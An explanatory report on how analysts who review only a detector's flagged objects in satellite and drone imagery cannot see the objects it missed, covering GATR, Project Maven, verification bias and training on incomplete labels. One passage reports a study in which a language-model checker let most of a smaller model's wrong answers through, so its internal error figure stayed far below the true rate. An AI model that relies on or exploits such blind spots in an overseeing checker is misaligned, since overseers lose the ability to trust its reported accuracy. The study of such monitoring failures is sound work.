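# Missed objects when analysts review only what a detector has flagged

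## How detectors flag objects and analysts review them

Imagery analysis is the use of pictures from satellites, aircraft and drones to find out what is on the ground or at sea. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use it to locate missile launchers, count aircraft and warn of troop movements. For most of its history, analysts searched images by eye. Increasingly, they use a detector, a computer-vision model that marks the places in an image where it finds an object of a given class, such as a truck or a ship. An analyst then looks at each marked place and confirms or dismisses the detection.

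This division of labour lets analysts catch false detections but hides missed objects. If the detector marks a rock as a launcher, the analyst sees the rock and rejects it. But if the detector misses a real launcher, the analyst has no detection to review, and the launcher stays unknown unless somebody looks at that spot for another reason. The chance that somebody will look there depends on how the software divides the image, which boxes it shows and how much of the surrounding ground it includes.

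### From image to stored result

Few builders of such systems have published the whole process from image to result. Lockheed Martin's engineers did so for GATR, their software for searching satellite images. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (Chern, Groener and colleagues, 2020) describes an image's path from the satellite operator's server to a box on an analyst's map. The engineers tested GATR mainly on gas-fracking wells, but also trained it on military aircraft.

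The software monitors a folder for new images. A single scene may cover hundreds of square kilometres, far more than a neural network can process at once, so the software cuts it into small, fixed-size tiles. For the wells, Chern and colleagues used tiles of 5,000 by 5,000 pixels, each covering a square 1.5 kilometres on a side at 30 centimetres per pixel. They then shrank each tile to a quarter of its width and height, because this made the search faster with little loss of accuracy.

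The network has learned from images in which people had drawn boxes around the objects of interest. For each new tile, it produces candidate boxes, each with a class label and a score that ranks how well the patch matches what the network learned. Detection is hard partly because the objects are small. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses overhead imagery for the US military and intelligence services, told The Cipher Brief, a security news site, that a typical object fills about 0.02 percent of the field of view. A face at an automated passport gate fills about 80 percent.

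Most candidates have low scores and are wrong, so the software discards any that score below a set threshold. Those that remain are called detections, or flags. GATR shows them as small green boxes on a zoomable world map and saves each one to a database with its object type, date, time, sensor and location. If the workflow requires an analyst's verdict, it is added to that record and may be used in an intelligence report or as a label for training the next version of the detector. If no candidate in a tile reaches the threshold, the database has no detection from that tile for an analyst to review.

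### Four outcomes and two ratios

Scoring a detector requires reference labels, which record the objects actually in the imagery. A correct detection is a true positive, and a false alarm is a false positive. A real object without a detection is a missed object, or false negative. A true negative is a place with no object and no detection. True negatives have no natural count in an image because empty ground doesn't come in units, but they can be counted by tile.

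Two ratios summarise the rest:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false alarms)

recall = true positives / (true positives + missed objects)

Precision is the share of detections that are real objects, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Medical researchers have long used recall, which they call sensitivity.

On a test set of 1,312 wells in Pennsylvania, Canada, New Mexico and Russia, the detector GATR reached a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.84. It found about 1,180 wells, missed about 130 and produced about 225 false alarms. An analyst who reviewed only the 1,400 or so boxes it drew would see every false alarm but none of the missed wells. Chern and colleagues knew about the missed wells only because people had labelled the wells beforehand, which took 404 hours for the full collection of 4,519 images. When they ran GATR over all of Pennsylvania,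 it covered 119,000 square kilometres in two hours and returned 3,200 wells, a count that includes false alarms and omits the wells it missed.

### What the analyst can see

"A human reviews every detection" is compatible with very different screens. What matters for missed objects is how much unflagged ground the screen shows.

Analysts see the most when they are shown the whole frame with the detector's boxes drawn on it, as in drone video with an overlay or a satellite scene they can pan across. They can then notice objects the detector missed. Whether they do depends on how much time they have and how the boxes affect their attention, which has to be measured by experiment. Where imagery is plentiful, many frames are never opened, so analysts have no chance to notice the objects missed in them.

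A narrower arrangement shows analysts only the tiles that contain at least one box. They can then spot a missed object only if the detector flagged something else in the same tile. Suppose a detector finds each object with probability *r*, independently of the others. Leaving aside false alarms, which can also bring up a tile, a missed object that shares its tile with *n* − 1 others reaches the analyst's screen with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*n* − 1). With a recall of 0.7, this is about 99 percent for a missed aircraft in a group of five and zero for one parked alone. Analysts are therefore likely to be shown missed objects at airfields and in convoys, but not a single launcher in a wood. The independence assumption is optimistic, because snow, haze or a good camouflage net may hide all five aircraft at once.

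In the most restrictive arrangement, analysts see only a queue of image crops around the detections. *Where are the Whales* (Robinson, Goetz and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, built at Microsoft and the US fisheries agency NOAA to look for whales in satellite images. The software flags patches of sea that differ statistically from the water around them. The reviewer sees one patch at a time, 100 metres square, and presses a button to label it as whale, ship, debris or one of thirteen other classes. The next patch then loads automatically. A patch leaves the queue after three people have labelled it. Reviewers can notice an object the detector missed only if it happens to lie in a patch flagged for something else.

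On a scene of 1,056 square kilometres off Cape Cod, the software flagged 220 points as possible whales. Three experts each labelled all of them in 31 minutes of combined effort, a little under three seconds per judgement, and looked at only 0.21 percent of the scene. One person searching the same area by hand would need about 35 hours, according to an earlier estimate cited by Robinson and colleagues. Nobody had searched that scene exhaustively, so the number of whales in the other 99.79 percent is unknown. The paper's recall figures, between 90 and 96 percent, come from three other scenes where earlier researchers had marked the whales.

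Analysts also review queues of flagged military objects. According to *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (2020), a detector in an earlier study of south-eastern China cut the search area 660-fold, to about 135 square kilometres. Reviewers checked about 2,100 candidate missile sites in about 42 minutes, or 1.2 seconds each, which was 81 times faster than a visual search of the whole area.

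*SaRNet* (Thoreau and Wilson, 2021) draws on the search for a paraglider pilot lost in the mountains of the western United States. More than 500 volunteers scanned satellite tiles for the missing wing, while others checked what they had marked. Thoreau and Wilson report anecdotally that checking was less tiring than searching, so analysts may well prefer reviewing flagged candidates to scanning whole tiles. They propose that a detector could either highlight candidates in the tiles that volunteers scan, or replace the scanning and send its candidates directly to the checkers. They present both options as ways to save labour, but the second makes it harder to catch objects the detector misses. A volunteer scanning a highlighted tile still sees 25 hectares of ground and could notice such an object, while a checker sees only a crop.

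### How many boxes can people check?

The score threshold determines which boxes reach these screens. Lowering it can only add boxes, so recall rises or stays the same, while false alarms tend to increase and precision usually falls. GATR's default threshold is the one that gives the highest harmonic mean of precision and recall on test data. Users can change it, and Chern and colleagues advise lowering it when a user wants high recall and cares little about false detections.

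Labour often limits how many detections analysts can review. Thoreau and Wilson admit that in a live search they set the threshold by how dense the detections looked, and they based a measure on this practice. For every whole number *k* up to 20, they find the lowest threshold that keeps the density below *k* detections per square kilometre and record the recall there. The score is the average of these recalls. They judged 20 detections per square kilometre, or five boxes in each of their 500-metre tiles, to be the most that was reasonable. Their best detector scored 41.8 percent. Its recall at the limit of 20 must be at least that high, because the average includes the stricter limits, but the score gives an idea of how much recall can be lost by limiting review when the object is a few pixels across. The score is also uncertain because the reference labels were whatever volunteers thought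 might be the wing.

In *SIMPL*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) train aircraft detectors on synthetic images. They estimate the effort of using a detector by assuming that people must inspect every detection to remove the false ones. A detection covers about 40 by 40 metres, or 0.16 percent of a square kilometre, so at one false alarm per square kilometre, false alarms require people to inspect only 0.16 percent of the imagery. At that false-alarm rate, detectors trained only on synthetic images had a recall of 0.99 for the Dash 8 airliner, 0.69 for the F-111 strike aircraft and 0.31 for the MiG-21 fighter. The military test sets were tiny (24 MiGs, including rotated copies of the same pictures), so the exact values mean little. The effort estimate counts the false alarms people inspect but leaves out the aircraft the detector misses, which included 69 percent of the MiGs.

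An invented example shows how the exchange rate worsens as the threshold falls. Take an area with 100 vehicles in it and a reviewer who spends three seconds on each box:

| Threshold | Boxes shown | Vehicles found | Vehicles missed | False alarms | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 88% | 4 minutes |
| Medium | 200 | 85 | 15 | 115 | 43% | 10 minutes |
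| Low | 1,000 | 92 | 8 | 908 | 9% | 50 minutes |

Lowering the score threshold from high to medium adds eight extra boxes for each extra vehicle found, and lowering it from medium to low adds 114. The last eight vehicles may be impossible to recover at any threshold if the network never proposed a candidate box for them.

A detector's results depend on the scene as well as on its threshold. On calm water off Argentina, Robinson and colleagues' software found 81 of 84 known whales with 276 false alarms. Two years later the same coast had whitecaps, and to find 54 of 59 whales they loosened the threshold and accepted 3,622 false alarms. That was 67 for every whale found and more than six per square kilometre, while they aim for fewer than about two flagged points per square kilometre. A team that kept to that limit would have had to tighten the threshold again, and it might have missed more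 whales while its reviewers noticed only that they had fewer points to check.

In any busy office, the people who set the detector's threshold probably raise it over time, because each false alarm gives them more work and a missed object gives them none that day.

### Maven

The main American example is Project Maven. The Pentagon launched it in April 2017 to run computer vision on drone video, and the project began training models for satellite images in 2020, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the subject. The name "Maven" now covers both the programme, which includes the detectors, and Maven Smart System, the software platform built by the data company Palantir, on which users see the detections along with much else.

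*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is the clearest public account of the platform. Models find and label potential targets in satellite or drone feeds, and each appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels, a step that the platform makes "quick and straightforward". In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user then selects a detected target on the same interface, compares the aircraft or guns that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a description of the agency's own programmes, lists feeds that carry detections into several other military systems and a plan to return more analyst feedback to the models.

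Manson's book quotes an officer describing the review step: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media (2026) adds, from an interview with Manson, that he was an army artillery targeter who had started out sceptical and who could see little of why the machine had flagged each target. This is one person's recollection and cannot show how carefully others review, but it fits the tempo the Army wants. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system, reports a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes Whitworth describing the same goal as "choosing and dismissing targets", which people can do only for targets the system has put forward. Probasco puts the corps' targeting cell at roughly 20 people, so if all of them did nothing else, each decision would get about 72 seconds of one person's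 time.

Public descriptions of Maven fit more than one of the three arrangements. Yellow boxes in a live feed suggest that analysts see the whole frame. Probasco writes that the system "automatically highlights images for intelligence analysts to review", which sounds as if they see only images that contain a detection. Descriptions of analysts accepting detections in rapid succession suggest a queue. Different users may well have different screens, so an auditor would have to establish what reviewers in each unit could see. Sources other than imagery also offer some protection, because a radar return or an intercepted signal can reveal a vehicle that the detector missed. According to CSIS, the platform as US Central Command used it drew on 179 data sources by 2024.

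Some products now skip review. According to Breaking Defense, Whitworth in June 2025 described a template labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) for reports that go out without human involvement. No analyst catches the false alarms in those reports before release either.

### Too much imagery, too few analysts

Analysts rely on detectors to flag objects because there is too much imagery for people to review in full. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day's imagery from Maxar's satellites. On that estimate, it would take about 31,000 analysts to keep up with one company, and the Pentagon's own drones and satellites collect far more. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched any of the footage. NGA expects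 that the volume of data may triple over the next five to ten years.

Without a detector, no one would look at much of the imagery, and recall there would be zero. An exhaustive human search is therefore usually the wrong baseline for a detector. Human searchers also miss objects. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that before Maven, five people would watch drone feeds all day and still miss a lot. Kraus retells a story of a live raid in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. A detector that misses a third of the launchers in imagery nobody would have opened still finds the other two thirds. The misses become a problem when a commander assumes that an unflagged area is empty.

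US intelligence and defence organisations still rely mostly on people to search imagery, according to *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026), whose information is current to January 2026. Pierson, NGA's former director for analysis, regards this as a strategic weakness and wants machine-first detection to be the default, with manual scanning kept for cases that require it "and justified as such". An analyst would then need a reason to search imagery in which the detector had flagged nothing, and most of the missed objects would be in that imagery.

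## What accept and reject decisions can measure

Analysts who review only flagged places build up a long record of decisions, with an accept or reject for each box. Managers can use this record to judge the detector for some purposes, but they cannot use it to find out how many objects the detector missed, as a small invented example proves.

Suppose a detector searches 10,000 tiles of satellite imagery that contain 1,000 vehicles. Each tile contains at most one vehicle, and the detector draws at most one box per tile. It draws 900 boxes. Analysts review them all without error, accepting 700 and rejecting 200. Precision can be calculated from the review log as 700 / 900, or 78 percent. Recall is 700 / 1,000, or 70 percent, but it can't be calculated from the log because the log doesn't include the total number of vehicles.

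### A table with an empty row

Each tile belongs in one of four cells:

| | Vehicle in tile | No vehicle in tile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 700 (accepted) | 200 (rejected) | 900 |
| Not flagged | unknown | unknown | 9,100 |

Review fills in the top row. In the bottom row the office knows only the total, because nobody opened those tiles. The missing entries happen to be 300 and 8,800, but any other pair that adds up to 9,100 fits the log equally well:

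| Vehicles in the tiles | Accepted | Rejected | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 700 | 200 | 50 | 78% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 200 | 300 | 78% | 70% |
| 5,000 | 700 | 200 | 4,300 | 78% | 14% |

Recall can't be calculated from the log, because the log contains the same two numbers, 700 accepted boxes and 200 rejected ones, whether recall is 93 percent, 70 percent or 14 percent. Adding the time, place and score of each box doesn't help, since all of these could be identical in the three cases. More data doesn't help either. With ten times as many tiles, the log might show 7,000 accepted boxes and 2,000 rejected ones, which would narrow the estimate of precision but leave recall as uncertain as before.

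From the log alone, we can conclude only that the detector missed between 0 and 9,100 vehicles, so its recall is between 7 and 100 percent. Outside knowledge can narrow the range. For example, if an intelligence estimate puts at most 2,000 vehicles in the area, recall is at least 35 percent, provided the estimate is correct.

An engineer might use the scores to guess how many real vehicles the software discarded. Analysts will probably accept nearly all the boxes with high scores and fewer of those just above the threshold, and the engineer could extend that trend below the threshold. This requires the scores of the discarded candidates and assumes that the trend continues where nobody has checked it. It also can't account for vehicles for which the network proposed no candidate.

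Even the measured precision is accurate only if the analysts are right, and a suggested answer can sway people. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, asked people to classify objects in photographs, sometimes with a suggested class. For kitchen objects, the suggestion raised the share of people choosing that class by 16.8 percentage points. For street scenes in the KITTI dataset, it made almost no difference. A box labelled "launcher" also suggests a class. If the analysts in the tile case wrongly accepted 50 of the 200 false alarms, the precision calculated from the log would be 83 percent, while the detector's real precision would still be 78 percent.

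### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades. Doctors usually send patients for a biopsy or another definitive test after a positive screening test, but seldom after a negative one. Estimates of the screening test's accuracy are therefore biased if they use only patients who had the definitive test, which is known as verification bias.

*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill. The screening test detects 80 of the 100, a recall of 80 percent, and raises 90 false alarms. Doctors verify all 170 people who test positive but only a tenth of the 830 who test negative, so they find 2 of the 20 missed cases. Among verified patients, the test caught 80 of 82 cases, so its recall appears to be 98 percent. Its precision is 47 percent both among verified patients and in the whole group, because precision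 depends only on people who tested positive, all of whom were verified.

The standard correction, which the researchers Begg and Greenes published in 1983, scales each group back up to its full size. In the terms of the tile case:

recall = (*p*₁ × *n*₁) / (*p*₁ × *n*₁ + *p*₀ × *n*₀)

Here *n*₁ is the number of flagged tiles and *n*₀ the number of unflagged ones. *p*₁ is the share of checked flagged tiles that contain a vehicle, and *p*₀ is the same share for checked unflagged tiles. In Alonzo's example, 2 cases among 83 verified negatives scale up to 20 among 830, so the corrected recall is 80 / (80 + 20), or 80 percent, which matches the true recall. In the tile case, if analysts opened 910 unflagged tiles at random and found 30 vehicles, the formula would give an estimate of 300 missed vehicles and a recall of 70 percent.

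The correction can be large. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 hospital patients with chest pain who had an ultrasound test for coronary artery disease. Doctors verified the results for 62.5 percent of those who tested positive and 6.9 percent of those who tested negative. The correction lowered the test's estimated recall from 74.1 percent to 24.0 percent.

The 24 percent estimate assumes that the 28 patients whose negative results the doctors checked were typical of all 407 who tested negative. If the doctors picked those 28 because something else about them looked worrying, disease was probably more common among them than among the rest, which would make the true recall higher than 24 percent. The same bias arises with imagery when analysts open an unflagged tile because a tip or an intercepted signal pointed to it.

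In pure accept-or-reject review, analysts check no unflagged tiles, so the bottom row of the table has no observations. *p*₀ is then zero divided by zero, and the correction formula gives no answer. This happens even though the assumption that is a problem for the chest-pain study holds here. Whether a tile gets checked depends only on whether the detector flagged it.

A spreadsheet that treats a blank count of missed objects as zero will report a recall of 100 percent. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, get the same 100 percent for an invented study in which doctors check 40 negative patients and find no disease. They show that the figure corrected for verification bias is unstable whenever the checks find only a few misses. Those 40 checks are still at least weak evidence that misses are uncommon, while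 a blank count is no evidence because nobody checked what the detector left unflagged.

Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, calls the case with no checked negatives "extreme verification bias". In his invented study, 82 patients have both a CT and an MRI scan for lung cancer. Doctors biopsy the 61 patients with at least one positive scan but not the 21 with two negative scans. Nobody knows how many of the 21 have cancer, so the recall of CT, of MRI and of the two together cannot be estimated. Adding a second detector therefore doesn't fill the empty row either, but it does make a comparison possible.

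### Comparing two detectors on the same tiles

Suppose the office runs another detector, B, over the same 10,000 tiles, and analysts review all its boxes too. They accept 840, against 700 for the original detector, A. If *V* is the unknown number of vehicles, B's recall is 840 / *V* and A's is 700 / *V*. Dividing one by the other removes *V*:

(840 / *V*) / (700 / *V*) = 840 / 700 = 1.2

B's recall is 1.2 times A's, however many vehicles there are. If there are 1,000 vehicles, B finds 84 percent of them and A finds 70 percent. If there are 5,000, B finds 17 percent and A finds 14 percent. The office can therefore decide which detector to buy, but it cannot tell whether either is good enough.

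Medical researchers use the same ratio. Coibion (1994), in *Is there a role for cervicography in the detection of premalignant lesions*, could not calculate recall because women with negative screening results had no biopsy, and instead divided one test's detection rate by the other's. In *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* (2013), women had three tests, and the definitive examination was available only for those with at least one positive result. The primary measures were again ratios.

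The cervical study also reported absolute recall, assuming that almost no woman with three negative results would have the disease. That may be reasonable for a smear, a virus test and a protein stain, which detect different things. It would be a poor assumption for three neural networks trained on much the same images, because a camouflage net that hides an object from one may well hide it from all three.

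The overlap between A and B adds more. Suppose the accepted boxes divide like this:

| | Found by B | Not found by B |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 630 | 70 |
| Not found by A | 210 | unknown |

Analysts now know of 910 vehicles, and A found 700 of them, so A's recall can be no higher than 700 / 910, or 77 percent. B's can be no higher than 92 percent. Each vehicle that both detectors missed lowers their true recall further. Estimating how many they both missed requires assuming that the detectors miss vehicles independently (capture-recapture). If B had found nothing new, the upper limit on A's recall would have stayed at 100 percent, which would be reassuring only if B were good at finding the kinds of vehicle that A misses.

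The only evidence that B is better comes from the 280 vehicles that just one detector found. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, checks whether a split of 210 to 70 could easily arise by chance if the detectors were equally good. The statistic is (210 − 70)² / (210 + 70) = 70, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. But the test assumes that each vehicle is an independent trial. The evidence is much weaker than it looks if most of the 210 came from a few convoys that A missed for a single reason, such as snow.

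An office with only one detector can find an upper limit on its recall by lowering the score threshold on some of its imagery and reviewing the extra boxes. In the invented threshold example earlier, the detector found 70 vehicles at the high threshold and 92 at the low one. An analyst who reviewed the extra 920 boxes would learn that recall at the high threshold was at most 70 / 92, or 76 percent, while the true figure was 70 percent.

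This comparison works only when the detectors search the same tiles and analysts judge both sets of boxes by the same standard, preferably without knowing which detector drew each box. If an office accepts 700 boxes in January and 840 in June, after upgrading its detector, it can't conclude that recall has risen by a fifth, because there may have been more vehicles in June.

### When accepted boxes become training labels

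Review produces training data with almost no extra work. Analysts' verdicts can serve as labels for training the next version of GATR, and NGA plans to return more analyst feedback to its models. Rejected boxes are useful because they identify the network's false detections. The danger is in places without a box, where analysts don't check for objects the detector missed.

During training, the network scores many places in each image. Where a place overlaps an object that people have marked, training adjusts the network to raise the score. Elsewhere it lowers the score, on the assumption that an unmarked place is background. If the only marks are boxes that analysts accepted, training raises the scores for the 700 vehicles found in the tile case and lowers them for the 300 missed ones, as it does for fields and roofs. *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026) calls this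 "false-negative supervision". Such supervision trains the network to repeat its misses.

Focal loss, a common training rule, makes this worse. It weights each place by (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the labelled answer and γ is usually 2. A patch of field that the network rates as 99 percent likely to be background gets a weight of 0.0001. A missed vehicle that it rates as 60 percent likely to be background gets 0.16, which is 1,600 times as much. This concentrates training on hard cases, but *S²Teacher* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule also treats unlabelled objects as hard background. The missed vehicles that a slightly lower threshold would have recovered are therefore among those that training suppresses most.

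The harm this does depends on which imagery the engineers use for training. If they use only tiles with an accepted box, a missed vehicle in an unflagged tile stays out of the training set. But at a crowded depot, missed vehicles will still be in the same tiles as accepted ones and count as background. And the new version will learn only from the kinds of vehicle the old version could already find.

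Lin and colleagues measured the cost of missing labels on DOTA, a public set of 2,806 aerial images with classes such as ships, planes and vehicles. They deleted most of the labels, trained detectors on what was left and scored them by mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall over all thresholds and classes:

| Share of objects labelled | Ordinary training | With S²Teacher |
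|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70.8 | not applicable |
| 14% | 63.3 | 69.1 |
| 7.9% | 57.2 | 64.6 |

With ordinary training, the score for small vehicles was 63.5 when 14 percent of all objects had labels and 43.0 when 7.9 percent did.

S²Teacher, Lin and colleagues' remedy, uses a second copy of the network to suggest labels for unlabelled objects. It starts with the most confident suggestions, discards those whose pixels don't resemble the class, and makes a label permanent once the network has found the same object repeatedly. This recovered most of the loss. Just reducing the weight of suspected unlabelled objects, so that they counted for less as background, raised the score by only 0.5 points. The shortage of examples may therefore have mattered more than the false background in this experiment, or the reweighting may have removed little of that background.

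The results don't apply directly to a detector that trains on its own accepted boxes, because Lin and colleagues deleted labels at random. The vehicles that kept their labels looked much like those that lost them, so a network could learn from the labelled vehicles to recognise the unlabelled ones. A detector tends to miss camouflaged, half-hidden or unfamiliar vehicles, and a network that suggests its own extra labels is likely to overlook them again. In the tile case only 30 percent of the vehicles lack labels, a far smaller share than in these experiments, so the overall score might fall less, but the loss would be concentrated on the vehicles that are hardest to find.

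Penquitt and colleagues provide evidence closer to the retraining problem. They relabelled four standard sets of street scenes and everyday photographs, which people had originally labelled to train and test detectors. Experts who checked samples found that 11.1 percent of visible objects had no label in the original Cityscapes data, 13.1 percent in COCO, 18.6 percent in Pascal VOC and 41.5 percent in KITTI. The KITTI figure includes objects in areas that its makers had deliberately marked "don't care".

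Penquitt and colleagues then scored existing detectors against both the original and the completed labels. On KITTI, a YOLOv8 detector trained on the original labels had an average precision of 74.7 against those labels and 26.7 against the completed ones. Grounding DINO, a general detector that finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of its supposed false alarms were real objects missing from the original labels. Part of YOLOv8's fall must come from the extra objects being small and hard to detect, but the contrast with Grounding DINO suggests that training on incomplete labels also made it miss them. Someone choosing between the two on the original labels would have picked YOLOv8, which does worse on the completed ones. KITTI was an extreme case, and on the other datasets the ranking of detectors changed little.

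Engineers can look for missing labels by running a different detector and having people check the boxes that match no label. Penquitt and colleagues tested this with Grounding DINO. Checking every unmatched box, however low its score, would have exposed at least 98 percent of the label errors, most of which were missing boxes. However, no more than about 2 percent of the boxes pointed to an error. Ranking the boxes by score and stopping at the best compromise found between 44 and 62 percent of the errors, depending on the dataset. Three specialised methods did worse than this ranking, although such methods had done well on artificial errors.

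Other remedies have two networks suggest labels to each other, so that one may supply what the other lacks. *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* notes that these methods assume a fixed list of classes, so training still treats a new kind of object as background. This would happen to a newly fielded launcher. It is probably safest to treat a tile as background only after somebody has searched all of it.

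Engineers can also test each new version before it goes into use. They keep some reviewed tiles out of training, run both the old and new versions over them, and have analysts check every box. If the old version finds 700 vehicles with 200 false alarms and the new one finds 660 with 60, precision has risen from 78 to 92 percent, and recall has fallen by 6 percent of its former value. If the office had run the new version only on new tiles, it would have seen the rise in precision but not the fall in recall.

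### Warning signs

A rising acceptance rate is the figure most likely to mislead. If someone raises the threshold in the original tile case so that the detector draws 600 boxes, of which 560 are real, analysts accept 93 percent instead of 78, but the number of missed vehicles rises from 300 to 440. The acceptance rate can also rise because the weather has cleared, because tired analysts have begun to confirm whatever they see, or because the detector has improved. An auditor who sees the rate go up should ask what happened to the threshold and to the number of accepted boxes on a fixed set of tiles.

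Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how much such an internal figure can differ from the true value. They used language models instead of imagery. A small model answered school mathematics problems, and a larger one checked each answer without access to the solution. Over several rounds of retraining on the checker's corrections, the error rate computed from the checker's verdicts stayed near 3 percent, while the true error rate, calculated from the known solutions, ranged from 14 to 32 percent. This was a single training run. The checker had a chance to catch every wrong answer, whereas an analyst who only accepts or rejects detections has no chance to catch a missed vehicle.

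In the same experiments, a fixed checker accepted 12 percent of the smallest model's wrong answers and 55 percent of those from a model 28 times as large, because the better model's mistakes were more convincing. A better detector's false alarms may likewise look more like real vehicles, and the acceptance rate may be high partly because analysts accept more of them.

Filters applied before review can also remove real objects. Robinson, Chugg and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping industrial poultry operations at scale with deep learning and aerial imagery*, searched the United States for poultry barns and then removed any candidate that had the wrong area or proportions or that touched a road. In tests, this raised precision by an average of 52 percentage points and lowered recall by 3 points. They could measure the loss because they had labelled test imagery. An office that reviewed only the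 boxes left after filtering would have seen the gain in precision but could not have measured the loss in recall. When they chose their model, they gave recall more weight than precision, since later processing can remove false alarms but can't find new objects.

Filters also tend to accumulate. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to a public collection of rules that flag suspicious activity on computers. When a rule raised too many false alarms, its maintainers often added an exclusion, a condition under which the rule would no longer raise an alert. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and about 87 percent were still in force three years later. Exclusions lasted just as long when no other rule in the collection covered the same method of attack. Of the exclusions based on a file's path, 64 percent would let an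 attacker with no special privileges avoid an alert by choosing the right filename.

Imagery offices may manage their filters better than this, but they face the same incentives. Someone who masks out a scrapyard because the detector keeps flagging wrecks there stops the false alarms immediately, and nobody has a reason to remove the mask later. Analysts would then see no box around a launcher parked in the scrapyard.

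The accuracy of a reported recall figure depends on how the total was counted. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased when reporting the results* (2010) describes screening trials in which investigators assume that anyone not diagnosed during the study is healthy, so their "observed" recall is a share of only the cases that somebody found. An imagery office would make the same mistake if it accepted 700 boxes, learned of 20 missed vehicles through other reporting, and reported a recall of 700 / 720, or 97 percent.

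Incomplete reference labels also distort measured precision. Robinson, Chugg and colleagues compared the barns their model detected with labelled facilities in ten Californian counties. The labellers had used a model to decide where to look and had not inspected everything. Precision was 83 percent in the areas they had covered, but overall precision would be 19 percent if every detection outside those areas were false. The researchers looked at some of those outside detections and found false alarms in the desert as well as likely poultry farms the labellers had missed.

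The detector's own accepted boxes are the worst reference labels for this purpose. If the office in the tile case used A's 700 accepted boxes as its test set, A's recall would be 100 percent because the set would contain only vehicles A had found. B finds 840 vehicles, but its recall would be 90 percent because it misses 70 of the 700, and its 210 extra vehicles would count as false alarms. The office would therefore keep A, even though B finds more vehicles.

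## Published figures on misses in US military and intelligence systems

An office can't calculate its detector's recall from its review log, so someone has to measure it separately. Officials and journalists have published a handful of accuracy figures for US military detectors, but none comes with both the number of objects in the imagery and the number of those the detector found, which are needed to calculate recall. Most of the recently published figures come from Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, as reported in reviews and interviews, and are for earlier years.

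| When | System and setting | Published figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Maven, first days on drone video | Correct about 60%, then 80% of the time | Trade press, no named official | Probably correct labels |
| From 2017 | Maven, Somalia | Wrong more than half the time | Manson | False alarms |
| 2021 | Experimental Air Force missile detector, new sensor angle | About 25% accurate, at 90% confidence | An Air Force general | Unclear |
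| Before 2022 | Maven, Afghanistan and the Philippines | 70% and 30% | Manson | Unclear |
| 2022 | Maven, Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | Manson | Probably misses, at least in part |
| After 2022 | Maven, Ukraine | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | Manson | False alarms |
| 2024 | Maven and army analysts, in tests | 60% against 84% | Bloomberg | Correct identifications, perhaps misses |

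### What "80 percent correct" could mean

The oldest figure comes from Maven's first deployment. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes software running on video from a small ScanEagle drone at an undisclosed site in the Middle East. A few days into the trial, the software identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60 percent of the time. After just over a week and several updates, this had risen to about 80 percent. The article doesn't identify who measured these rates, and it doesn't give the amount of video or the reference labels.

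A figure of "80 percent correct" can describe detectors that miss very different numbers of objects. In a clip with 100 vehicles, a detector that draws 50 boxes, 40 of them on vehicles, has a precision of 80 percent and misses 60 vehicles. A detector that marks 80 of the vehicles, along with 320 rocks and bushes, has a recall of 80 percent and misses 20. A detector that finds 50 vehicles, draws no false boxes and names the right type for 40 of them is correct on 80 percent of the vehicles it finds and misses the other 50.

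The article's wording best fits a figure for how often the software named objects correctly, since it describes software that sometimes labelled an object wrongly and an analyst who then corrected it. If the team counted only correct names, the figure excludes objects that the software did not box.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Maven, told Government Executive that the team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days. The filmed area had more scrub, fewer buildings and different animals than the training video. In 2018, the defence news site C4ISRNET described the method, based on remarks by Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, Maven's deputy chief. An analyst who saw a mistake, such as a palm tree labelled as a person, could press a "train AI" button on the screen. The software saved the frames before and after that moment, labellers corrected them, and the developers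 returned a new version within about a day.

In Floyd's example, the analyst makes a correction after seeing a box that is wrong, so much of the rise from 60 to 80 percent may have come from fewer false alarms. An analyst could presumably also press the button for an unmarked person, but only after noticing that person without the detector's help.

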